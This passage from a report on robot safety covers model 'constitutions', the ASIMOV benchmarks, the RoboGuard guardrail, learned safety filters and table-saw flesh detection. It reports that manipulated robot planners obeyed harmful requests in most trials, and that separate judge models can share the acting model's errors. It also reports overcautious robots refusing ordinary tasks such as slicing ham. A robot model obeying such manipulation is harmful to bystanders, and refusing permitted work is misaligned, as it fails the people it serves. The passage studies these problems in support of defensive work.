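5. Merge the rules into a constitution, adding each one only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
6. Amend each rule. The model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that situation, and repeats the process.
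7. Have people review and edit the result.

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot surgeon could not make the first incision. Amending the law to allow harm that prevents greater harm lets the surgeon operate, but a simple program can no longer check the rule, because comparing harms needs judgement. After about ten rounds of amendment, the rules tend to become general and wordy.

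Sermanet and colleagues also explain why a model with common sense still needs written rules. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may have learned too little about safety. A shared text gives them all the same standard. People can read it, change it for a factory or a hospital, and see which rule the model relied on when it refused an instruction.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

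Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called ASIMOV to measure whether models judge danger as people do. One part uses the altered pictures. Another uses reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments, which a model rewrote as scenes described by the injured person. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget to use the guard. A third part consists of moral dilemmas, some from science fiction.

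The evaluation sets contain 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A smaller set of photographs tests whether the model uses the image, because an instruction such as "Place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the image shows.

The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In the normal mode, the model judged the instructions. In the other, they told it to reverse its own ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. They wanted to find out how much of the safety came from the written rules. The table gives the percentage of answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, that agreed with people's labels.

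| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| What a good person would do, one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
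| 128 rules from pictures, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the best constitution's average across the two modes. Almost all of the difference from 58.6% comes from the mode with reversed values. For an ordinary model, the same constitution raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points. Even that comparison is uneven, because the researchers asked the model without a constitution whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. They also compared 339 constitutions, and the best score among so many on one set of questions is usually partly due to luck.

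The results for hospital injuries were better. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without a constitution and 94.7% with a six-rule one, which roughly halves the errors. This set has only 163 human labels, so the difference is about eight answers.

The scores in the mode with reversed values show the benefit of specific wording. A rule about being a good person fails when the model's idea of goodness is wrong, whereas a rule against leaving a fenced area means nearly the same thing to a malicious model as to a kind one. But the specific constitutions are long. The best one has 300,000 characters, roughly 50,000 words, and would take hours to read and slow down every decision. Amending a constitution does not always improve it either, since the Three Laws did worse after amendment.

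In a live demonstration, a user asked the model whether to apply the tool at the left of a table to whatever was on the chopping board. With a banana on the board, the model correctly identified the tool as a knife and found no violation. With a hand there, it gave a violation score of 92%, cited its rule against harming living things, and recommended removing the hand. In another session, it flagged cutting a banana as a violation because it classed the banana as fragile. Such a model might prevent an injury to a delicatessen worker but also refuse ordinary tasks such as slicing ham.

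### Later tests and newer robots

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video, along with tests of whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. The paper reports results for the leading models of September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

Given written descriptions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models did worse at judging actions. They correctly judged how an action would change the danger 74% of the time, and how severe the likely injury would be afterwards 66% of the time. A robot needs these judgements more than it needs to label a scene as risky, because it has to choose what to do next.

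The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, but only modestly lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury were wrong by 0.75 seconds on average.

To test whether models respect the limits of a robot's body, the researchers gave each model an image and a rule, such as that one arm can carry 10 kilograms and heavier objects need both arms. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of answers broke the rule. Many of the mistakes concerned the shape of the gripper, which suggests that models learn more about everyday accidents than about robot hardware.

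Training can reduce these errors. A robotics model was trained on 200 more examples in which it listed every object in the picture and marked whether each one met the rule before answering. It then broke fewer rules than any of the leading models. More computation for reasoning also helped, especially for smaller models, but a robot can't always wait for the result.

Gemini models wrote most of the scenes in both versions of the benchmark, so the test was unlikely to include dangers that such a model could not generate. The hospital reports reduce this problem because they describe real injuries, but those injuries happened when there were almost no household robots.

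Google DeepMind has since built this kind of judgement into its robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that considers safety before acting and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the model's successor, which appeared on 30 July 2026. In it, a vision-language-action model moves the robot, and a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans and supervises the job.

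Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model follows safety instructions and detects nearby people significantly better than the previous version. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work once the area was clear. This resembles speed-and-separation monitoring, except that a general model has to recognise the person and call the stop function.

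The release came with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct other software. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to the robot's tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tests resemble a robot's decisions at work more closely than multiple-choice questions about a photograph do.

However, its developer, Google DeepMind, does not yet allow users to rely on the model for safety-critical applications, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property (*Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). Operating a slicer beside a person is clearly such an application.

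### Turning general rules into formal constraints

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that combines a model's flexible judgement with formal constraints, which are more rigid but easier to verify. A language model decides what the general rules require in the current scene, and a conventional program makes the robot's plan comply.

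Before the robot starts work, a designer writes a few general rules and a description of the actions the robot can take. The researchers used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places, the routes between them, and the objects and people it has found.

A trusted language model receives the rules and the map. It never sees the user's request, so the user can't talk it into an exception. The model reasons step by step about each rule and writes the resulting constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. If the rules produce constraints φ₁ to φₙ, the complete specification is

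φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where ∧ means "and", so the plan has to satisfy all of them.

Suppose the map shows a slicer with an open guard and a colleague beside it. From the rule against harming people, the trusted model might write

¬start(slicer) W close(guard).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "until, or forever if that never happens", so the arm must not start the slicer until it has closed the guard.

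The second program turns this formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. The automaton starts in a "guard still open" state. The action "close guard" leads to a state in which starting the slicer is allowed. Starting it any earlier leads to a failure state with no way out. The program then follows the proposed plan through the diagram, one action at a time. The plan "seat the ham, close the guard, start the slicer" ends in an acceptable state, so the arm may carry it out. If the plan omits closing the guard, it ends in failure, and the program replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the specification.

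A theorem guarantees that the plan this second stage outputs satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the robot's main model proposes, but it doesn't establish that φ_safe is correct. If the trusted model fails to account for jammed guards that can look closed, the program will enforce a constraint that doesn't protect anyone.

### What the tests found

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against people who try to make a robot misbehave, because they considered this the worst case. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including colliding with a person and blocking an emergency exit, and worded each in ten ways. They ran these 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per method of manipulation. They also gave the robot ten harmless tasks, such as finding an object.

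The unprotected planner complied in only 1.3% of trials when someone directly asked for the harmful behaviour, but in 92.3% under the most effective manipulation. The RoboGuard guardrail reduced the latter rate to 2.3%. When the attacker could see the guardrail's internal workings and adapt to them, the rate was 5.2%. The robot completed all the harmless tasks with or without the guardrail.

The failures arose in the writing of the constraints, which the theorem does not cover. In some trials, for instance, the trusted model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, harmful behaviour rose from 4.3% to 12.8% of trials when the model did not reason step by step.

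On a real wheeled robot, the guardrail stopped all 35 harmful requests and again allowed ten harmless tasks. In one trial, the map contained no people at first, so there was no constraint about them. When the robot found somebody, the trusted model wrote a new constraint that kept the robot from colliding with them, which a fixed list of forbidden places could not have done.

The results are good evidence that a separate check can resist manipulation. They are weaker evidence that the check doesn't interfere with legitimate tasks, because searching for an object is well within what the rules allow. Slicing ham beside a colleague would be a better test. Even with no failures in 35 independent trials, the true failure rate could be almost 9%. The researchers also acknowledge that the guardrail needs an accurate map, and that this kind of logic may not suit situations where safety depends on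 the physics of movement, as with the slicer's coasting blade.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judging model is useful only if it catches errors that the acting model makes. The probability that a harmful action gets through is

P(harmful proposal) × P(approval, given a harmful proposal).

Suppose the acting model proposes something harmful once in 100 jobs, and the judge approves one in 20 harmful proposals. If their errors are unrelated, the robot causes harm in one job in 2,000. But both models may receive the same camera image and mistake the same gloved hand for ham. If shared errors like this lead the judge to approve half of the harmful proposals, the robot causes harm in one job in 200, ten times as often.

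RoboGuard's planner and trusted model were both GPT-4o, so there is a serious possibility that they would fail in the same way. Hiding the user's words from the trusted model prevents one cause of shared failure, but it does not correct a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge or an error in the map.

Sermanet and colleagues consider whether an attacker could compromise the second model too. They argue that a separate "safety brain" with fixed instructions and protection against tampering would be harder to attack. They tested a second check on seven driving situations in which someone had already manipulated the main model into proposing a dangerous command. Without a constitution or other aids, the check judged 71.4% of the cases correctly, and with several of the constitutions it reached 100%. The test shows that a second check can help, but seven situations are too few to estimate how often it would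 fail. They left the design of the complete secure system to future work.

Nobody can prove that a model's judgement is correct in the way that an engineer can prove a property of a safety filter, so testing would have to take the place of proof. To match the reliability normally expected of a protective stop, a model that made one safety judgement a minute would need to make less than one dangerous error in 60 million judgements. To show with 95% confidence that the model met this target, a tester would need about 180 million independent judgements without a dangerous error, far more than the 319 scenes in the text part of ASIMOV-2.0 could provide.

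Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will eventually let AI systems meet such standards. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they enter service, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The person who assesses the delicatessen would still have to establish what the robot may do there.

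Timing is another problem. Hansen and Xu report that when Gemini Robotics ER 2 had to identify when an event happened in a video, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels about 1.5 metres in that time. That may be precise enough for deciding when to stop pouring coffee, but it is much too imprecise for keeping a blade 10 centimetres from a hand.

### Judgement above hard limits

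Most people who develop these models answer that they never meant judgement to replace physical limits. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it passes through every slice. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a design in which the safety brain sits between the robot's main model and its low-level controls.

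At the delicatessen, the general model would decide whether the arm should slice ham for this customer now, while a locked guard kept hands away from the blade whatever the model decided. The model's errors would then matter mainly for hazards that no hard limit covers, such as the pistachios, where the realistic alternative is often no automatic protection. A model that detected nine out of ten such hazards would fail any industrial standard, but it would still prevent most of the allergic reactions, provided that staff kept asking customers about allergies instead of relying on the robot.

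This reply works only if the model can add restrictions but cannot remove the hard limits. A misread image that makes the model wrongly refuse to start the slicer only keeps a customer waiting, but if the model could also open the guard when it concluded that nobody was near, someone could lose a finger because of the same error.

The reply also brings the general-model view closer to the case for default constraints. RoboGuard's three rules are default constraints, since a designer writes them once and they apply to every task. The language model then interprets what "harm" means in the current scene. The two views still disagree about how much a controller should depend on that interpretation when a simpler measurement would be enough.

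Adding a judge can also make a robot too cautious to be useful. *LEASH* (2026) reports tests of foundation models controlling a real robot. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never safely moved a cleaver around a hand or passed a small knife to a person. In many trials, the robot never began the movement. Hard limits beneath the model can prevent some injuries when the model wrongly decides to act, but they can't make an overcautious model do the task.

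## Can a robot recognise a hazard nobody listed?

Hard limits and general models both depend on recognising a danger before it does harm. To obey a default constraint such as "do not cut people", the delicatessen arm has to detect that a person is there, identify the tool as one that cuts, and predict that its next action will bring the tool into contact with the person. A failure at any step can injure someone. If each step succeeded 95% of the time when the earlier ones had, the arm would recognise the danger about 86% of the time.

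### Three steps at the slicer

Suppose the colleague slides a gloved hand under the ham to straighten it. The camera above the counter records only the ham. Even with a complete model of blades and a perfect prediction of the carriage's path, the arm would still cut her, because nothing in its data represents a hand. If the arm were programmed to treat every space the camera can't see as if it might contain a hand, it would never slice, because a ham always hides some space from the camera. A second camera or a better guard would help more than a more capable model.

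The second step fails if the shop buys a cheese wire, a thin steel wire with a handle at each end. The arm detects the colleague's hand and predicts that the wire will press against it, but treats this like contact with string because the makers listed knives, slicers and saws and did not think of wires. A general model's broad knowledge is most useful at this step because, as Sinha and colleagues argue, nobody can list every such danger. For listed hazards, a default constraint completes the step in advance.

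Suppose the arm took off the slicer's guard two steps ago to clear a piece of rind, and the guard is lying behind the bread. The arm detects the colleague's hand, and its model includes the fact that blades cut, but its prediction still includes a guard between the hand and the blade. A planner like Weld and Etzioni's would avoid this mistake because it tracks the changes its own actions make. But it would miss the change if the colleague had removed the guard herself.

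### The frame problem

Every action has many effects, few of which matter. Pushing a meat slicer's carriage moves the ham, warms the motor and shakes the counter, but it may also drag a sleeve into the blade. The frame problem here is the difficulty of finding the important effects without examining all the others.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs of Tufts University imagines a robot with one rule, that it must not knock down a tower of drinks cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns the cans of each colour. If the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else, it refuses. But if the operator turns it to face the red tower and then tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody has told it that driving into a tower knocks the tower down.

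A programmer can easily add that fact. But the red tower may be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple into it. If the robot can also throw objects, move towers or repaint them, the programmer has to work out the consequences of each new ability.

Adding every relevant fact creates the opposite problem, because the robot can spend too long reasoning. Briggs borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which one robot misses a basic implication of its action, a second gets lost in irrelevant implications, and a third fails to act because it is still listing the implications it has decided to ignore. A robot that checked every way an operator might trick it could become just as slow.

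Large models have probably eased the second half of this problem. A language model asked what could go wrong with a slicer will mention cut fingers without first working through less relevant facts, such as the motor's temperature. However, a robot also has to identify the relevant danger in the middle of a long job, without being asked.

### Tests on household hazards

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with nine language models. In the first part, the models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner. In the second, they wrote complete plans for 243 household tasks, each in a scene with about 12 possible hazards and 96 objects. To microwave a slice of potato, for example, a model might have to remove a metal spoon from the microwave, avoid a metal plate and an expired potato, and close the fridge afterwards.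 A text simulator carried out each plan and checked it for hazards.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions judged safe | Tasks completed safely, no safety guidance | Tasks completed safely, best guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

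Task length explains some of the gap. A model that avoided each of 12 hazards 99.2% of the time, independently, would complete about 91% of tasks without a violation. Without guidance, however, only 37.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were free of violations. Gemini could recognise almost every hazard when asked about it, but its plans often failed to account for those hazards.

The guidance included written guidelines and examples of safe plans. The guidelines alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's safe completions from 35.8% to 67.5%. But GPT-5 had written them as a summary of the hazards in the test, so they effectively listed the hazards. The 35.8% figure is therefore the better estimate for unlisted hazards. Newer models may do better, but the simulator gave these models a perfect description of every object, which a camera cannot provide.

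*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images from a physics simulator instead. Its 161 household scenarios contained 388 risks, some of which appeared only as the robot worked, such as a stained plate inside a closed cabinet. None of the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, completed as many as 40% of the tasks safely. InternVL3-78B, an openly available model, completed 71.4% of the tasks but only 32.3% safely. It met only 18.3% of the safety conditions that applied before a risky step, such as closing a slicer's guard before starting the blade, but 81.8% of those that applied after one, such as turning off the stove.

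A model can also avoid a hazard without naming it. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to describe the risks before planning, it named 42.7% of them. When told to think about risks first, it met 67.9% of the safety conditions that arose, though it completed only 29.8% of the tasks safely. It had probably learned some safe habits that don't depend on identifying a risk, such as turning off a stove after cooking.

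Both tests concern models that plan. The models that move a robot's arm may recognise even less. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The models were trained only on the safe versions. As they became better at those, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones, and the same happened on a real arm. The test did not ask the models to name hazards, so it can't show whether they recognised the danger.

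Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. A separate model that could block actions also missed some dangerous ones, and training the robot to refuse dangerous tasks failed when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports that ten families of robot models produced movement in response to every harmful instruction. However, it counted any movement above a tiny threshold as unsafe, so the result shows that the models rarely refused, but not how often they would have hurt someone.

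None of these tests took place in a shop, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a robot would recognise hazards in a delicatessen. Benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents remain concentrated in household simulators, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

### Filters that learn from examples

A safety filter can learn to recognise some dangers from images without anyone describing them in a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one built for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. An equation for how the sweets slide inside a soft bag would be extremely hard to write, but anyone can label a photograph of spilled sweets.

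The system first learns a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts how z will change after each action. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from people's labels to give a negative number when sweets have spilled. The system then approximates

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. This is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the calculation of how close to danger the robot would get at best, applied to the latent state. A negative V means that the sweets will spill whatever the robot does, even if they are all still in the bag. If the proposed action would make V too low, a learned backup action replaces it.

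Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They tested the filter on a controller that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A well-trained controller lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not make it less safe or stop it from lifting the bag.

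The filter also worked with Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model could not predict how they would move. If so, the filter recognised a bag of sweets but failed at the third step.

The filter also needs recordings of failures. A laboratory can spill 150 bags of sweets to get them, but it can't cut people's hands. Engineers could use rubber hands, but the filter might then learn to detect rubber instead of the danger. Engineers also have to recompute V for each new danger. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that avoids recomputing V by accepting an image of the new danger while the robot is in service, but a person still has to recognise the danger and supply the image.

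### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A world model can make absurd predictions about situations missing from its training data. In one simulation, a car drove into an obstacle that the model had not been trained on, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the crash.

Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe is about as close as these systems come to recognising an unlisted hazard. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained several networks to predict the next latent state. When their predictions differ too much, the filter treats the action as unsafe. In a simulation where a car had learned only from safe drives, the filter correctly classified as dangerous most of the region the car had never entered.

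In simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier learned filter and 20% with the new one. But the new filter's extra caution made it override the robot's actions 37.7% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the earlier one, and the share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. The new filter also reduced collapses on a real arm playing Jenga when the researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had knocked the tower over.

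*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each prediction with what the cameras then record while the robot works, and becomes more cautious when the predictions are wrong. This would help if the arm handled an unusually slippery ham, as long as the first error was harmless.

Being unfamiliar is different from being dangerous, though. A customer's strange hat is harmless, while a ham with a hand hidden under it can look exactly like an ordinary ham. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, the filter must treat them the same way. It will either allow the injury or refuse to slice even when no hand is there.

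Sometimes a robot can tell a safe situation from a hazardous one only with another sensor. In Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), an arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A safety filter with an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed. In another task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. With only a camera, the world model estimated the chance of a spill at less than 20% in over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor as well, it made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

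### Asking a person

When the arm is unsure, it can stop the blade and ask. Briggs suggests that his can-tower robot, when ordered to go straight, should point out that doing so would knock down the red tower. An operator who has confused the towers can then correct the mistake. To tell a mistake from bad intent, the robot needs to find out whether the operator knows the rule, understands what the order will do and still wants it done.

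The robot also has to decide whether to believe the operator's answers. One of Briggs's imaginary robots accepts the operator's claim that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. After one forbidden order, another stops believing anything the operator says, which makes it useless to people who have made an honest mistake.

The figures from Farag and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time a robot's questions would take. Suppose the delicatessen arm takes 600 actions a day, six of them unsafe, and asks a person whenever its model classifies an action as unsafe. Suppose also that each question takes 30 seconds. With Gemini 3 Pro's error rates, the arm would ask roughly 141 questions a day, 135 of them unnecessary, which would take 70 minutes. It would miss an unsafe action about once every three weeks. With Qwen3-32B's error rates, it would ask roughly 45 questions a day,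 which would take 22 minutes, but it would miss an unsafe action every two days.

The number of unnecessary questions would probably be lower in practice, because many safe actions in the test closely resembled unsafe ones. But if more than nine in ten questions are false alarms, busy staff will soon start saying yes without looking. Their answers would then provide little protection when a hand really is in the way.

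In principle, the robot should ask when

pH > c,

where p is the probability of harm that the answer would prevent, H is the cost of that harm, and c is the cost of the interruption. If losing a fingertip is 100,000 times as bad as answering a question, the arm should ask whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. Checking that a model's estimates are accurate at that level would take hundreds of thousands of cases.

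Asking also takes too long when a hand is already moving towards the blade, so the arm has to stop first. And the robot won't ask if it detects no uncertainty. The camera-only filter would not have triggered a question about the wax, because its images did not reliably distinguish hot wax from wax that was about to overheat.

### What result would favour each view

A useful experiment would put the same robot arm in 20 unfamiliar shops, with dummy hands and with hazards chosen by people who had not built the robot. Researchers could compare a short list of default constraints, an assessment of each shop, and a general model with no list of hazards.

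The case for default constraints would be much stronger if a few crude limits on blades, heat and force prevented nearly all serious injuries, and adding a general model prevented few more. That would mean most unlisted hazards still cause harm in ways that somebody has listed. A cheese wire, for instance, might not be on any list of hazards, but it injures people by cutting them, as a knife does. The tests described here did not measure how many injuries such limits would prevent.

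Large differences between shops would favour assessing each one separately, especially if an engineer could remove most of the remaining failures by moving a camera or adding a sensor. The wax experiment gives some support for this, because the frequent failures stopped when the robot had the right sensor.

The strongest evidence for the general-model view would be a model that worked as safely without a list as with one, including with unfamiliar tools, and did not stop much more often. Farag and colleagues found evidence against this in the models they tested, where Gemini 3 Pro improved from 35.8% to 67.5% when given written guidelines. The case for writing hazards down in advance would be much weaker if a newer model reached 67.5% without the guidelines, working from camera images on a real robot.

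## Do built-in protections reduce injuries?

Tests with dummy hands can show how often a robot arm would cut someone, but not how people behave after working beside it for a year. They may remove a guard that gets in the way, or become careless because they trust the machine to stop. General-purpose robots are too new for there to be much evidence of this, but table saws, cars and factory machines have longer records.

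### A saw that detects skin

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. This makes it the most similar of these machines to the delicatessen slicer. Most table saws rely on a removable blade guard. The American company SawStop sells saws with a second protection that still works when the guard is off.

The blade carries a small electrical signal. As Oregon State University explains, the human body conducts electricity and stores charge much better than wood does, so the signal drops when skin touches the blade. The saw then sends a surge of current that burns through a fuse wire holding back a strong spring. The spring pushes an aluminium block into the blade's teeth, which dig into it and jam. The blade's momentum pulls it below the table. SawStop's *Our Patented Active Injury Mitigation (AIM) SAFETY TECHNOLOGY*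 puts the whole sequence at less than 5 milliseconds.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tested such a saw with a rubber probe that had the electrical properties of a person. The Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports cuts between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep when the probe moved at 1 m/s. The Commission proposed a limit of 3.5 mm for all table saws, because deeper cuts often need surgery. If depth is roughly proportional to hand speed, a hand moving at the 1.6 m/s that robot standards assume could get a cut about 4.5 mm deep. Hands probably move much more slowly in most saw accidents, though the Commission's data on hand speed came from SawStop's inventor.

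This is a default constraint in hardware. It works whatever the user is building, and the user doesn't have to define what a hand is. Users can override it with a bypass mode, which turns off detection for cutting aluminium and very wet wood because these conduct electricity and would trigger the brake. SawStop's saws turn detection back on at the next start. When it is unclear whether a material would trigger the brake, University of Texas' *Sawstop PCS31230-TGP252 Tablesaw* suggests a test cut in bypass mode, which leaves the user without the brake's protection during that cut.

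The comparison with the slicer fails because ham is wet and salty. It would probably trigger the brake on the first slice, so the shop would have to leave the slicer in bypass mode all day. A camera system made by Altendorf is closer to what the delicatessen needs. It detects hands near the blade from above, but costs more than $15,000, according to *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* from the Power Tool Institute, a trade association of tool manufacturers. It would also have to recognise gloved hands.

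### Guards that come with the saw

The Commission estimates that table saw blades caused 49,176 medically treated injuries in the United States in 2017, at a cost to society of $3.97 billion. Most of that cost is a dollar value assigned to pain and lost quality of life. Amputations made up about 9% of the injuries and more than half the cost.

Since January 2010, a voluntary industry standard has required new table saws to come with a modular guard, which is easier to remove and refit than older designs. The Commission found no statistically significant trend in blade injuries between 2010 and 2021, even though a study of injuries in 2017 seemed to show that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the standard. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021.

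These findings are hard to reconcile. The number of saws in use grew by about 16% over the period, and the Commission says that saws with modular guards became the majority. If half the saws had become seven times safer, and people used them as much as before, emergency departments should have treated about 20,000 injuries in 2021. Most likely, careful people bought the newer saws, or the 2017 study misclassified many of the older ones. The guard type was unknown in about a fifth of the study's cases.

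Many users also took the new guards off. The Power Tool Institute examined 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 and told the Commission that about a third involved saws with modular guards. More than half of those users had removed the guard before the injury. People remove guards to see the cut better or to make cuts that are impossible with the guard on. So protection that comes with every machine may achieve little if people have to remove it for ordinary work. The same would be true of a robot's base layer if staff had to suspend it several times a day.

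### The dispute over flesh detection

Flesh detection avoids this problem when cutting dry wood, because it doesn't block the view or the cut. SawStop gave the Commission data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which involved a severe injury. This is good evidence about what happens after someone touches the blade, but it doesn't show how often people touch it. The Commission assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries.

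The Power Tool Institute argues that people touch the blade more often when they feel safe. It calculates from SawStop's data that contact is nearly five times as likely on a SawStop saw as on a conventional one. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since the owner must replace a brake cartridge after each activation, whereas someone who nicks a finger on an ordinary saw may tell nobody. But even if contacts are five times as frequent, a brake that prevents 90% of the harm from each one would still halve the total harm. Contacts would have to become ten times as frequent to cancel the benefit.

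The two sides also disagree about costs:

| | CPSC | Power Tool Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of blade injuries | $3.97 billion | At least 50% less |
| How often the brake activates | About once in 9 years, from SawStop's figures | More than once a year, including false alarms |
| Increase in the price of a small saw | $285 to $700 | $900 to $1,000 |
| Net effect of a mandatory rule, per year | Gain of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion | Loss of $388 million |

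False alarms could add substantially to the rule's cost, because each activation costs the owner $155 to $210 for a new cartridge and blade, by the Institute's figures. At one activation a year, a small saw that lasts ten years would need $1,550 to $2,100 of parts. With the Commission's other costs, the total is roughly $1,800 to $3,200 per saw, compared with a benefit of about $3,150, so the rule would roughly break even at worst. If injuries also cost half as much as the Commission estimates, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits.

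Neither side is neutral about the other's numbers, and the Institute represents companies that would have to redesign their saws. But the SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that represents small businesses, also called the Commission's analysis of small firms' costs deficient in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024). On the other side, the National Consumers League claims in *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* that the technology prevents 70% to 90% of injuries.

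### Why there is no rule

SawStop's founders petitioned for a mandatory standard in 2003. The Commission proposed one in 2017 and a revised version in 2023, but never adopted either. On 20 August 2025, under new leadership, it announced that it was dropping the proposed standard. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects to rules that raise costs, restrict choice or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any new attempt would require a new proposal.

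Patents were central to the objection about competition. SawStop had already won an order barring a rival Bosch saw from the country. It offered to give up one patent if the rule passed, but it owned more than 100. In May 2024 it sued Felder, whose technology the Commission's staff had named as a possible alternative. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, Feldman and Dziak (2024), both commissioners at the time, took the lawsuit as evidence that SawStop meant to control the market.

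The withdrawal shows that a protection can work and still not reach most machines, not that flesh detection fails to prevent injuries. If one company owned the only practical way to keep a robot's blade away from hands, a law requiring that protection in every base layer would give the company similar power over its competitors.

### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide better evidence, because millions of similar vehicles have been driven with and without the same kind of protection. Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Like a default constraint, it works on every journey without being set up for a particular road.

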